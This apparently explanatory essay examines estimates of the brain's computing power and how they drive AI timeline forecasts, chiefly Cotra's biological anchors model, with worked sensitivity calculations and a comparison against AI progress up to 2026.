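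*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) recounts two estimates that Ray Kurzweil made in 2005. He assumed 10^16 signals across synapses per second and 1,000 calculations for each, so emulating a brain would take 10^19 calculations per second. But he thought 10^16 would be enough to do the same job as every region of the brain, because models of whole regions had needed far less computing than one would expect from their neurons. The estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, and the gap could easily be larger.

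Sandberg (2016) similarly argues in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that the energy use of an AI built from scratch may depend on how it handles high-level concepts rather than on billions of separate nerve signals. It could then have little to do with the energy an emulation would need. He allows for an exception if the human way of thinking turns out to be the best or the easiest to build.

Even for a machine that only has to do the brain's tasks, it is much harder to prove that 10^15 FLOP/s is required than that it is enough. One working program would prove that it is enough, but proving that it is required would mean showing that no possible program could manage with less, including programs nobody has thought of. Carlsmith points out this asymmetry, which explains why his upper figure is so cautious. He has no proof that 10^17 is enough, so he can't rule out a requirement of 10^20.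 But he has even less reason to say that 10^20 is required, because every argument for a high number is based on the computing power that one way of imitating neurons would need.

Because of the same asymmetry, a high estimate of how much computation neurons perform does not imply that AI needs that much. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right that a level 6 emulation takes 10^25 FLOP/s, and if level 6 is detailed enough, then 10^25 FLOP/s is enough for human-level performance, but this does not show whether 10^15 FLOP/s would also be enough.

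### Dettmers and Byrnes

In a 2015 blog post, Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher who works on making neural networks run efficiently, put the brain at roughly 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's figure of 10^15. He followed a signal through a neuron and compared each stage with a convolutional network, the kind of AI program then used for recognising images. He concluded that one neuron does about as much computation as a small network of this kind. He also argued that runaway progress in AI was unlikely this century.

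Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, responds to estimates of this kind by arguing that an AI has to run the algorithms that the brain's neurons carry out, but doesn't have to simulate the neurons. A cell may need complicated chemistry to perform a step that a computer performs with a few operations. In 2023 Byrnes estimated a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC could run a human-level AI at human speed, once somebody had found and refined the right algorithm. Such a PC runs at very roughly 10^14 FLOP/s.

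Byrnes is right that Dettmers could describe the neuron perfectly and still be wrong about AI, because his figure estimates the computation needed to imitate the brain's parts with one kind of program. Later work has also weakened the figure as an estimate of that computation. The Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, which imitates a pyramidal cell with far less computation than a convolutional network, brings the total for 86 billion neurons down to about 2 × 10^18. But this model covers only one kind of cell and leaves out learning, so it doesn't completely refute Dettmers.

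Nobody has written down the brain's algorithms, so Byrnes can't count the operations they require. His 75% rests on a judgement about how simple those algorithms will turn out to be. Someone who expects the brain to depend on thousands of specialised tricks, each fitted to the odd properties of its cells, has no strong reason to accept that judgement. The disagreement is about how much of a neuron's complexity matters for the brain's computation, and the experiments on neural detail haven't settled that.

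### How little the large simulations contribute

The simulations by IBM, Fudan University and others are the only programs that have actually run at this scale, but they play almost no part in the main estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom review the large simulations of their time, but find them too different from one another to reveal reliable trends. They calculate the figures in their table by multiplying counts of the brain's parts. Carlsmith's formula doesn't use a simulation either. He cites IBM's cat-scale paper on how complicated the hardware becomes, and another large simulation as an example of running out of memory. Zanichelli and colleagues mention Fudan's 14,000 chips only as a sign that a human-scale model needs a large cluster.

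They have good reasons for this. A simulation's running time depends heavily on its code and its hardware, and its inputs are often assumptions themselves. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an earlier paper on Fudan's model, describes a run in which neurons fired seven times a second on average and each simulated second took 65 seconds. The number of spikes reaching synapses was:

47.8 trillion synapses × 7 spikes per second = 3.3 × 10^14 per second

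This lies within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^15, but only because two differences partly cancel. The model has fewer synapses than he assumes, and its neurons fire at least seven times as often. The team chose both the synapse count and the firing rate, so the agreement is not evidence about real brains.

Simulations are more useful for checking how much computing power a given level of detail requires. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku used about 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP per neuron for each second of brain time. At that rate, simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would take 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The roadmap's level 5 estimate of 10^22 is about five times higher, which is good agreement for such a rough table. The agreement is partly luck, because the roadmap assumes far more compartments per neuron, and the Fugaku program presumably offsets some of that difference by doing more work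 in each.

The mouse figure is also twice the 10^21 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably not required to match the brain. The two don't conflict, because the simulated cortex performs no task, so the computing power it uses is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what matching the brain requires.

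## How brain estimates become dates

The simplest way to turn a brain compute estimate into a date is to extend the trend in computer prices until an affordable machine matches that estimate. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and the 2008 roadmap all did this. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) instead used the brain to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI. Under either method, an error in the brain estimate shifts the date by an amount that depends heavily on how fast computing power grows.

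### Waiting for the hardware

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) breaks down the retina estimate behind his forecast. Each of the retina's million output fibres sends about ten signals a second, and robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to compute each signal. He estimated that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.

retina = 1 million × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

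brain = 10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec's paper *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998) extends past trends and predicts that cheap machines will have the required hardware in the 2020s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls an earlier forecast in which he scaled the retina up by the number of neurons, got 10^13, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach that by about 2020 or 2030. His later estimate was ten times higher, but the date hardly changed, because computing power would grow tenfold in only a few years on the trends he was extending.

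In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. His brain estimate was 200 times Moravec's, but he also arrived at the 2020s because he expected the growth rate of computing to keep rising. He predicted human-level AI in 2029, which left a few years to develop the software, which he expected to come largely from studying the brain.

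For each level of detail in their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the year in which $1 million would buy a fast enough computer if past trends continued.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 4: spikes and synapses | 10^18 | 2019 |
| 5: ion channels and compartments | 10^22 | 2033 |
| 6: small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 |
| 7: proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 2048 |
| 8: states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 |
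| 9: positions of protein complexes | 10^30 | 2063 |
| 10: every molecule | 10^43 | 2111 |

The computing requirement rises by 25 orders of magnitude from level 4 to level 10, and the date moves 92 years later, so each factor of ten adds about 3.7 years. The workshop's favoured levels, 4 to 6, are only 25 years apart. Even very large disagreements about the brain look manageable if computing power keeps growing exponentially.

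An emulation also needs more than a fast enough computer. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to include the other requirements by generating 100,000 random scenarios. For each one, a program randomly chose a level of detail (usually near level 5), a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a path for future computer prices, and dates for a working brain scanner and for enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a running model. Emulation arrived once the computer was affordable and both the scanner and the neuroscience were ready.

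Emulation arrived before 2064 in half of the scenarios where it arrived, and the middle half of the arrival dates ran from 2053 to 2080. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of those scenarios, and neuroscience in 35%. In 20% of all scenarios, computers never became good enough. That share rose to 51% when Sandberg used a different set of historical price data, although the median date was only five years earlier, at 2059. He recommends taking the predictions with "a great deal of salt", since most of the inputs are his own guesses. His model is still an improvement on the roadmap's table, because it includes requirements other than a fast enough computer.

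### From a brain to a training run

Cotra forecast transformative AI (the "TAI" in her title), not brain emulation. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She considered one route to it, in which a developer trains a single very large model and then runs many copies. Her forecast gives the year when somebody could afford that training run.

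Cotra starts with 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, the middle of Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17, and multiplies it by ten. The extra factor allows for AI models being less efficient than brains, as Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers. Cotra chose ten by judgement, drawing partly on a comparison by Paul Christiano, who found that human inventions typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts.

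The resulting model performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, which is the time the model needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second. For a person reading, that is three or four words. If compute were measured per ordinary second instead, the same model would seem to need more of it when run faster.

The next step is to estimate the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and Cotra thinks a human-speed model would do this 0.1 to 10 times a second. From the resulting range of 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, she settles on about 30:

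parameters = 10^16 ÷ 30 = 3 × 10^14

That is slightly less than the number of synapses in a human brain and about 2,000 times the size of GPT-3, the largest well-known language model of 2020.

Larger models need more training data. Cotra's central estimate is that the number of data points grows with the number of parameters, P, raised to the power of 0.8. If F is the model's FLOP per subjective second and each data point takes H subjective seconds, then:

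training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

She tries this on a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumes that the model needs 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters, which puts it between a bee and a mouse. She also assumes that each attempt at learning a game takes an hour.

data points = 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 = 6.5 × 10^10

training = 10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10 = 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

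At 2020 prices this comes to about $200 million, which in her view explains why nobody had done it. (Her printed formula has 10^11 where the number of parameters should be, but her answer matches 3 × 10^9.)

For the human-level model, the same formula gives 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP multiplied by H. Cotra calls H the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Feedback comes almost at once for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that runs a company.

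Cotra considered horizon lengths from one second to several years plausible. The argument for long horizons is that a transformative AI would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution probably gave people this ability by selecting over whole lifetimes, so a developer might also need months or years of simulated experience to tell a better learner from a worse one. On the other hand, a model may be able to do long tasks as a series of short ones. Karnofsky's example is an essay, which a model could write by repeatedly adding a good next sentence, without having trained on whole essays. Human feedback can also stand in for distant results, as when an adult praises a child for brushing their teeth.

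### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges and treated each as a separate anchor. The short range has a midpoint of 32 seconds, the medium range about nine hours and the long range about a year. She added three anchors that use biology in other ways.

| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
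| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

Putting the middle values into her formula gives 2 × 10^32, 2 × 10^35 and 2 × 10^38 FLOP for the three neural-network anchors. These are 2 to 20 times higher than her medians, which she got by multiplying probability distributions instead of single values.

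The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because AI models need far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, had trained on roughly 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. She then ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the amount used to train the StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, and assigned less probability to everything up to 10^27. She reasoned that if so little computing were enough, a company would already have built transformative AI, or at least have made a fortune. These two adjustments raised the median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

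The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized model but gives it a horizon of 1 to 32 years and only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of information in human DNA. It uses the size of the genome because evolution searched over small genomes that build large brains, rather than over the brains themselves. Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such a compact program. She found the anchor more useful as a guess at how much of a model's training has to involve long horizons.

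For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^21 animals alive at any time and 10^4 FLOP/s per animal, which assumes that nearly all of them were tiny worms. The result was 10^41 FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists several of the many corrections critics have proposed, including 10^45 FLOP for one way of simulating the Earth as well as the animals, and 10^60 FLOP for simulating every molecule. These corrections would hardly change forecasts for this century, because 10^41 FLOP was already mostly out of reach and the anchor has a weight of only 10%.

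The weights are Cotra's own judgement. She thought there was about an 80% chance that the compute of the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, but said she could see how someone else might choose one third. Using one third would make the model's dates much later, even with the same brain estimate.

### When somebody can afford it

These totals assume the algorithms of 2020. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve them every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she started with a study in which the computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because a simple, well-understood test is easier to make progress on than an AI that nobody has built. She also capped the total gain, with limits ranging from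 100-fold for the lifetime anchor to 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor.

She assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that the price per FLOP would halve every two and a half years, up to a limit of about a millionfold improvement. She expected spending on the largest training run to be $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

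A simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor in 2045 shows how these combine. By then its algorithms have reached their cap of a 1,000-fold gain, and hardware prices have halved ten times:

training compute needed = 3 × 10^34 ÷ 1,000 = 3 × 10^31 FLOP

computing per dollar = 10^17 × 2^10 = 10^20 FLOP

cost = 3 × 10^31 ÷ 10^20 = $300 billion

If the US economy grows by 3% a year from about $21 trillion in 2020, 1% of it will be $440 billion in 2045, which would be enough to pay for the run. In 2040 the same run would cost $1.2 trillion, but the largest budget would be about $180 billion.

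Cotra's full model repeats this comparison for every year. It estimates how much computing somebody could afford that year, then adds up the probability, across all the anchors, that this would be enough. According to Epoch AI, a research group that explained the model in 2022, the resulting probability of transformative AI is about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. It reaches 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. If none of her anchors is enough, she assumes that transformative AI doesn't arrive this century.

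The probabilities cover only part of her uncertainty. She gave the training requirement a very wide distribution, but used fixed paths for prices and spending and fixed halving times for algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who argued that this made the model overconfident. The criticism seems right, since an error in a fixed growth rate compounds over 30 years without widening the range of dates.

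### How far an error in the brain estimate moves the date

If the true brain figure is k orders of magnitude higher than the forecaster assumed, training compute under the lifetime anchor also rises by k orders of magnitude, because it is the brain's FLOP/s multiplied by a fixed number of seconds. The genome anchor rises by the same amount, because the size of the genome doesn't change.

The neural-network anchors rise by more. The model's FLOP per subjective second goes up by k, and so does its parameter count, because Cotra keeps the two in a fixed ratio. The data it needs therefore go up by 0.8k.

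rise in training compute = k + 0.8k = 1.8k

Cotra rounds this to "about ~2" orders of magnitude in training for each order of magnitude in model size. The exponent of 0.8 is uncertain. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best way to use a training budget is to increase data in proportion to parameters, which would make the rise 2k.

Whether the evolution anchor changes depends on why the brain estimate was too low. If each synapse does more computation than the forecaster thought, the worms' synapses probably do too, and the anchor rises by about k. If the human brain just has more synapses than expected, the anchor doesn't change.

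The delay is the rise divided by g, the number of orders of magnitude by which effective compute grows each year:

delay in years = 1.8k ÷ g

A fairly slow rate would combine a 30% yearly gain from algorithms with a hardware price that halves every two and a half years and a budget that doesn't grow:

g = log 1.3 + (log 2 ÷ 2.5) = 0.11 + 0.12 = 0.23

A fast rate would combine four times as much training compute each year with algorithms that get three times as efficient:

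g = log 4 + log 3 = 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08

The fast rate is close to recent growth in effective compute. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 article puts that growth at 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra's assumptions implied.

Setting k = 2 would raise the brain estimate from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, and k = 6 would raise it to 10^21, the figure Tim Dettmers proposed in 2015.

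| Yearly growth in effective compute | Neural-network anchors, k = 2 | Neural-network anchors, k = 6 | Lifetime and genome anchors, k = 2 | Lifetime and genome anchors, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (g = 0.23) | 15 years | 46 years | 9 years | 26 years |
| 3.6-fold (g = 0.56) | 6 years | 19 years | 4 years | 11 years |
| 12-fold (g = 1.08) | 3 years | 10 years | 2 years | 6 years |

The formula works in the other direction too. If 10^13 FLOP/s is enough, the neural-network dates move forward by 3 to 15 years.

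Including training makes a forecast more sensitive to the brain estimate. A forecast based only on hardware, like Moravec's, has no data requirement, so an error of one order of magnitude in the brain estimate changes the compute requirement by one order of magnitude instead of 1.8. At the roadmap's 3.7 years per order of magnitude, an error of two orders of magnitude shifts a hardware-only forecast by about 7 years, and an error of six shifts it by about 22.

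At the fast rate, the argument about neural detail changes the forecast date surprisingly little, because Carlsmith's full range of four orders of magnitude spans less than seven years, compared with 31 years at the slow rate.

### How long fast growth can last

Developers can't keep up the fast rate for very long, because much of it comes from increased spending. If hardware prices halve every two and a half years, each dollar buys 1.32 times as much computing a year later. To get four times as much, developers have to make up the remaining factor of three by spending more or training for longer. Training runs can't keep getting longer for many years, so most of that factor has to come from higher spending.

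Suppose the largest run costs $1 billion, the figure Cotra expected for 2025, and the limit is 1% of a $30 trillion economy:

room for growth = $300 billion ÷ $1 billion = 300-fold

time to use it up = log 300 ÷ log 3 = 5.2 years

If the largest run already costs $10 billion, spending would reach the limit in about three years. The limit is Cotra's guess and governments might exceed it, but a tenfold higher limit would add only two years.

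Algorithmic progress might also reach a limit. Cotra capped the gain for her medium-horizon anchor at 1,000-fold. Algorithms improving threefold a year would reach that cap in 6.3 years, or in 2026 if the gain began in 2020. She had little evidence for the caps, so this is a weak reason to expect a slowdown, but it shows how far her assumptions are from threefold improvement every year.

The delay also depends on growth after the original date, not on growth today. Suppose that the fast rate lasts for five more years beyond that date and then falls to the slow one. For k = 2, the extra 3.6 orders of magnitude still take only about three years. For k = 6, the requirement rises by 10.8:

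first five years = 5 × 1.08 = 5.4 orders of magnitude

the rest = (10.8 − 5.4) ÷ 0.23 = 23 years

The delay is then 28 years instead of 10. If the fast period ends before the original date, even k = 2 delays the date by the full 15 years. A small error in the brain estimate therefore barely changes the date during the fast period, but a large one can push the date past the end of that period.

### What the mixture of anchors absorbs

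An error in the brain estimate should shift a forecast that mixes several anchors less than one that relies on a single neural-network anchor, because the lifetime and genome anchors rise less when the brain estimate rises.

In 2050, on Cotra's assumptions, a budget of about $510 billion would buy 2 × 10^32 FLOP, and a 1,000-fold gain in algorithms would make that worth 2 × 10^35 of the FLOP in her table. Suppose that each anchor's requirement follows a bell curve on a scale of orders of magnitude, with the median from the table and a standard deviation of 4. (Cotra's own curves have less regular shapes.) Suppose too that the error concerns what each synapse does, so that the evolution anchor rises by k. The chance that the requirement is within reach by 2050 is then:

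| Error in the brain estimate | Medium-horizon anchor alone | Cotra's mixture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 51% |
| k = 2 | 24% | 29% |
| k = 6 | 0.6% | 6% |

The 51% is close to Cotra's actual 47%, so the simplification is probably good enough here. With an error of six orders of magnitude, the single anchor gives almost no chance of transformative AI by 2050, while the mixture gives a 1 in 17 chance. More than half of that chance comes from the lifetime anchor, which has only 5% of the weight.

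Mixing the anchors has much less effect on the median. In the same calculation, the median requirement rises by 3.3 orders of magnitude for k = 2 and 9.8 for k = 6, compared with 3.6 and 10.8 for the medium-horizon anchor alone. The mixture's median stays close to that of the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight and is in the middle of the set. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 article similarly reports that removing all the other anchors barely changes the forecast.

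A forecaster who greatly raised the brain estimate would also have to reconsider the anchors' weights. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because it implied that companies could already afford transformative AI. With a brain estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s, a lifetime of brain activity comes to 10^30 FLOP, far more than anyone could buy in 2020, so that objection would no longer apply. The lifetime anchor would then deserve more weight, which would offset some of the delay from the higher estimate.

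Mixing the anchors at all is debatable. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his main criticism in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* is of the draft's "ecumenical" approach. A commenter there points out that Bayesian reasoning combines two estimates of the same quantity by weighting each by its precision, which would produce one fairly narrow estimate between the anchors instead of a wide spread across them. But that method suits independent measurements, such as two weighings of the same object. Cotra's anchors are rival ideas about what training an AI resembles, and most of them share the same brain estimate, so treating them as independent evidence would make the forecast look far more certain than it is.

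Changing many inputs at once can make a forecast look more stable than it is. In 2022 Astral Codex Ten entered different assumptions into Cotra's spreadsheet. It gave the lifetime, evolution and neural-network anchors 20% each, dropped the genome anchor, and cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP. It also assumed slower economic growth, slower hardware progress and faster algorithms. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but some of these changes bring the date forward and others push it back, so the small shift shows little about how much each one matters.

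### What else moves the forecast

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Her range runs from one second to a billion seconds, which adds nine orders of magnitude to the range for training compute. Carlsmith's range for the brain spans four orders of magnitude, which the neural-network formula turns into 7.2 for training compute, so the brain estimate adds almost as much uncertainty. Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers found the treatment of task type, which the horizon length represents, the most contentious part of the analysis.

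The growth rates matter more than either. Growing from AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP to the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10^34, an increase of 11.5 orders of magnitude, takes 49 years at the slow rate and 11 at the fast one. At the fast rate, no plausible correction to the brain estimate changes the date by 38 years. Yet Cotra put most of her effort into the training requirement. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that, by her own account, she spent relatively little time on hardware prices, algorithms and spending. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress.

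Experienced forecasters disagreed with Cotra about some of these inputs. In the XPT, a 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests) predicted future hardware prices and spending on training. With their forecasts in place of hers, her model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Asked directly for the same probability, the median superforecaster said 3.75%. They evidently did not believe that affordable compute was the main obstacle, and a better estimate of the brain's FLOP/s would not have changed their minds.

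## Brain-anchored forecasts compared with the AI that was built

Some critics thought that better inputs could not make a forecast like Cotra's reliable. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Forecasters can now check both Cotra's forecast and Yudkowsky's argument against the six years of AI development since Cotra's report.

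### The 20-watt analogy

Yudkowsky thinks comparing a computer's FLOP/s with the brain's is as bad a way to forecast human-level AI as comparing their power use. Nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because neurons and chips use energy in very different ways. He thinks the FLOP/s comparison looks better only because nobody knows in detail how a brain or a future AI uses its computation.

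He does point to one known difference. A typical neuron can't fire more than about 200 times a second, so in the time it takes to recognise a face, the brain can fit in perhaps 100 sequential steps. It compensates by doing a vast number of things in parallel. A chip can do billions of steps in sequence, and it can imitate parallel work by doing the pieces in turn, but slow parts working in parallel often can't replace a long sequence. Some tasks that take the brain a huge number of operations may therefore take a chip relatively few.

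In Yudkowsky's account, the arrival date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing an AI needs at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a reliable graph. Cotra allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computing required halves at a steady rate, but he doubted that this could represent a change of method. He calculated that her rate made algorithms about 50 times as efficient in 2021 as in 2006. If so, researchers using 2006 methods could have matched any AI of 2021 with 50 times as much computing, which he found absurd.

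He also noted that forecasters habitually put human-level AI 30 years ahead, a pattern known as Platt's law. Astral Codex Ten reported in 2022 that Matthew Barnett tested this on a set of past forecasts. The fit was poor until Barnett excluded predictions later than 2100, which left a median forecast of 25 years ahead. The pattern is a reason to be suspicious of Cotra's forecast, but it can't show which step of her argument is wrong.

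### A bound instead of a date

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, and started recognising images and speech just as its power use approached the brain's. Something similar had happened with computation. This is a good answer to the analogy, but it relies mostly on AI's own record of improving with compute, and uses the brain only to estimate how far along that record to look.

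He also read Cotra's result as a soft upper bound, because she had estimated the cost of one expensive route, training an enormous model, and someone might well find a cheaper route before anyone could afford that one. Cotra used the result as a central estimate, because her model left out obstacles such as a shortage of training data.

A bound of this kind holds only if the compute-intensive approach works. Yudkowsky suspected that it didn't, and that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. That guess now looks wrong, since the leading systems of 2026 are still large language models. But their developers have added reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, so nobody has tested exactly the system he had in mind.

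Other replies addressed the 2006 example. Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to Open Philanthropy, argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while research labour had grown by only a few, and that researchers tend to find new methods once they have enough compute to experiment with. Vanessa Kosoy objected that no amount of compute would let a 1960s-style chatbot compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that each algorithm has a range in which more compute helps, and that new algorithms mostly extend that range.

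Christiano also gave figures for chess. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less computing than the winner. Modern hardware would have cut the cost far more than 1,000-fold. But nobody could practically scale the 1995 software up to the standard of 2015. The apparent size of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which year's performance one tries to match, and this turned out to matter a great deal for Cotra's forecast.

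### Alexander's review

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, went back to the forecast in 2026. He judged a median in the 2050s no longer plausible, since by his account current forecasts mostly run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He found that Cotra had been close on spending and hardware prices. A simple check supports him:

Cotra's largest run for 2025 = $1 billion × 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10^26 FLOP

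According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The five-year forecast was very accurate for a quantity that had grown more than a thousandfold.

Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithms, which became about 200% more efficient each year, whereas Cotra had assumed about 30%. By his figures, algorithms account for about three-quarters of her underestimate of effective compute. Longer training runs, which she had ignored, contributed a little.

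The image-classifier study behind Cotra's estimate implied a gain of 68% a year. Her estimate would still have been far too low if she had used that figure unadjusted. The study measured progress against a 2012 performance standard that had become easy to meet. Later research found that apparent progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, much as Christiano's chess comparison suggests.

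Alexander also describes a test by John Crox, who in 2025 put Epoch AI's growth figures into a successor to Cotra's model and got a forecast of 2030.

### Was it the growth rate or the requirement?

Alexander thinks that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. The simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, with everything else left as Cotra had it, supports this only on one condition:

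| Algorithmic progress | First year in which the largest budget covers the run |
|---|---|
| Cotra's pace, total gain capped at 1,000-fold | 2045 |
| Threefold a year, same cap | 2044 |
| Threefold a year, no cap | 2033 |

Faster algorithmic progress barely moves the forecast date under her cap, because algorithms reach the limit in 2026 and then stop improving. The date moves to the early 2030s only if the cap is also removed, and algorithms would then have to be 1.6 million times as efficient by 2033 as in 2020. Alexander's diagnosis is right about the years he could measure, but it produces an early date only if it also holds in future years.

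Critics of his review replied that estimating the compute requirement was the hard part of the job, and that Cotra got it badly wrong. This explanation can be tested by keeping her growth rates and asking what requirement would have given 2030:

effective compute in 2030 = $5.7 billion × 1.6 × 10^18 × 16 = 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP

error in the requirement = 3 × 10^34 ÷ (1.5 × 10^29) = 200,000-fold

An error in the brain estimate is unlikely to explain the whole factor of 200,000. Each order of magnitude in that estimate changes the requirement by 1.8 orders of magnitude, so the brain would have to run on only about 10^12 FLOP/s, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. A shorter horizon length could explain it more easily. Nine hours divided by 200,000 is 0.16 seconds, roughly the time a person takes to read part of a word and close to the horizon of a model trained to predict the next piece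 of text.

The critics may be right, but nobody can measure the compute requirement until transformative AI exists. The two explanations also overlap. Algorithmic progress is by definition a fall in the compute needed for a given result, so unexpectedly fast progress and a starting estimate that was too high can look the same in the data.

Yudkowsky's explanation is harder to judge. In 2024 developers found that models did much better if they could reason at length before answering, which uses compute when the model runs as well as when it trains. Alexander doesn't count this as the change of method that Yudkowsky predicted. Some critics do, and Epoch AI's estimate that the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5 gives them some support. But training compute across the industry has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was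 too late, but much less right about why, because the method Cotra had extrapolated improved faster than either of them expected.

### Training runs beside the anchors

Developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and, more speculatively, 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4. When it has to infer compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

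There is no reliable public figure for the leading models of late 2026, but the size of the computers gives a rough idea. If a developer trained on 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, at 40% of their peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, the total would be:

200,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds = 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP

Extending the fivefold trend from Grok 4 would give several times more. Even 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times the computation a brain would perform in 32 years at 10^15 FLOP/s.

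Cotra's anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to adjust the newer run's compute for six years of algorithmic progress. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they are now 729 times as efficient, and 10^27 FLOP is equivalent to 7.3 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Position of a 10^27 FLOP run in 2026 | Years to close the gap at 10.7-fold a year |
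|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 73 times above | – |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 14 times below | 1.1 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 4,100 times below | 3.5 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 41,000 times below | 4.5 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 140 million times below | 7.9 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 140 billion times below | 10.8 |

The last column assumes that growth continues at its recent pace, which it probably can't do for a decade. If algorithms had improved at only 30% a year, the same run would count as about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, below even the lifetime anchor.

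Developers have therefore used more compute than the lifetime anchor's median without producing transformative AI, but they have not quite reached the short-horizon median. This refutes neither anchor, because Cotra's estimate for each spans several orders of magnitude. But if transformative AI arrived in the next two or three years, it would have taken much less compute than her central anchor suggested.

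Alexander goes further and says that AI's progress on longer tasks has ruled out the short-horizon anchor. He cites METR, which measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can do would take a person. By early 2026 systems could do tasks of several hours, far beyond the anchor's seconds, and still fell short of human-level AI. But he confuses two kinds of horizon. METR measures the length of the tasks a finished system can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is about how soon feedback arrives during training. A model may learn from quick feedback and still complete long tasks, as in Karnofsky's essay example. If anything, METR's results are mild evidence for short horizons.

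### What it takes to run one

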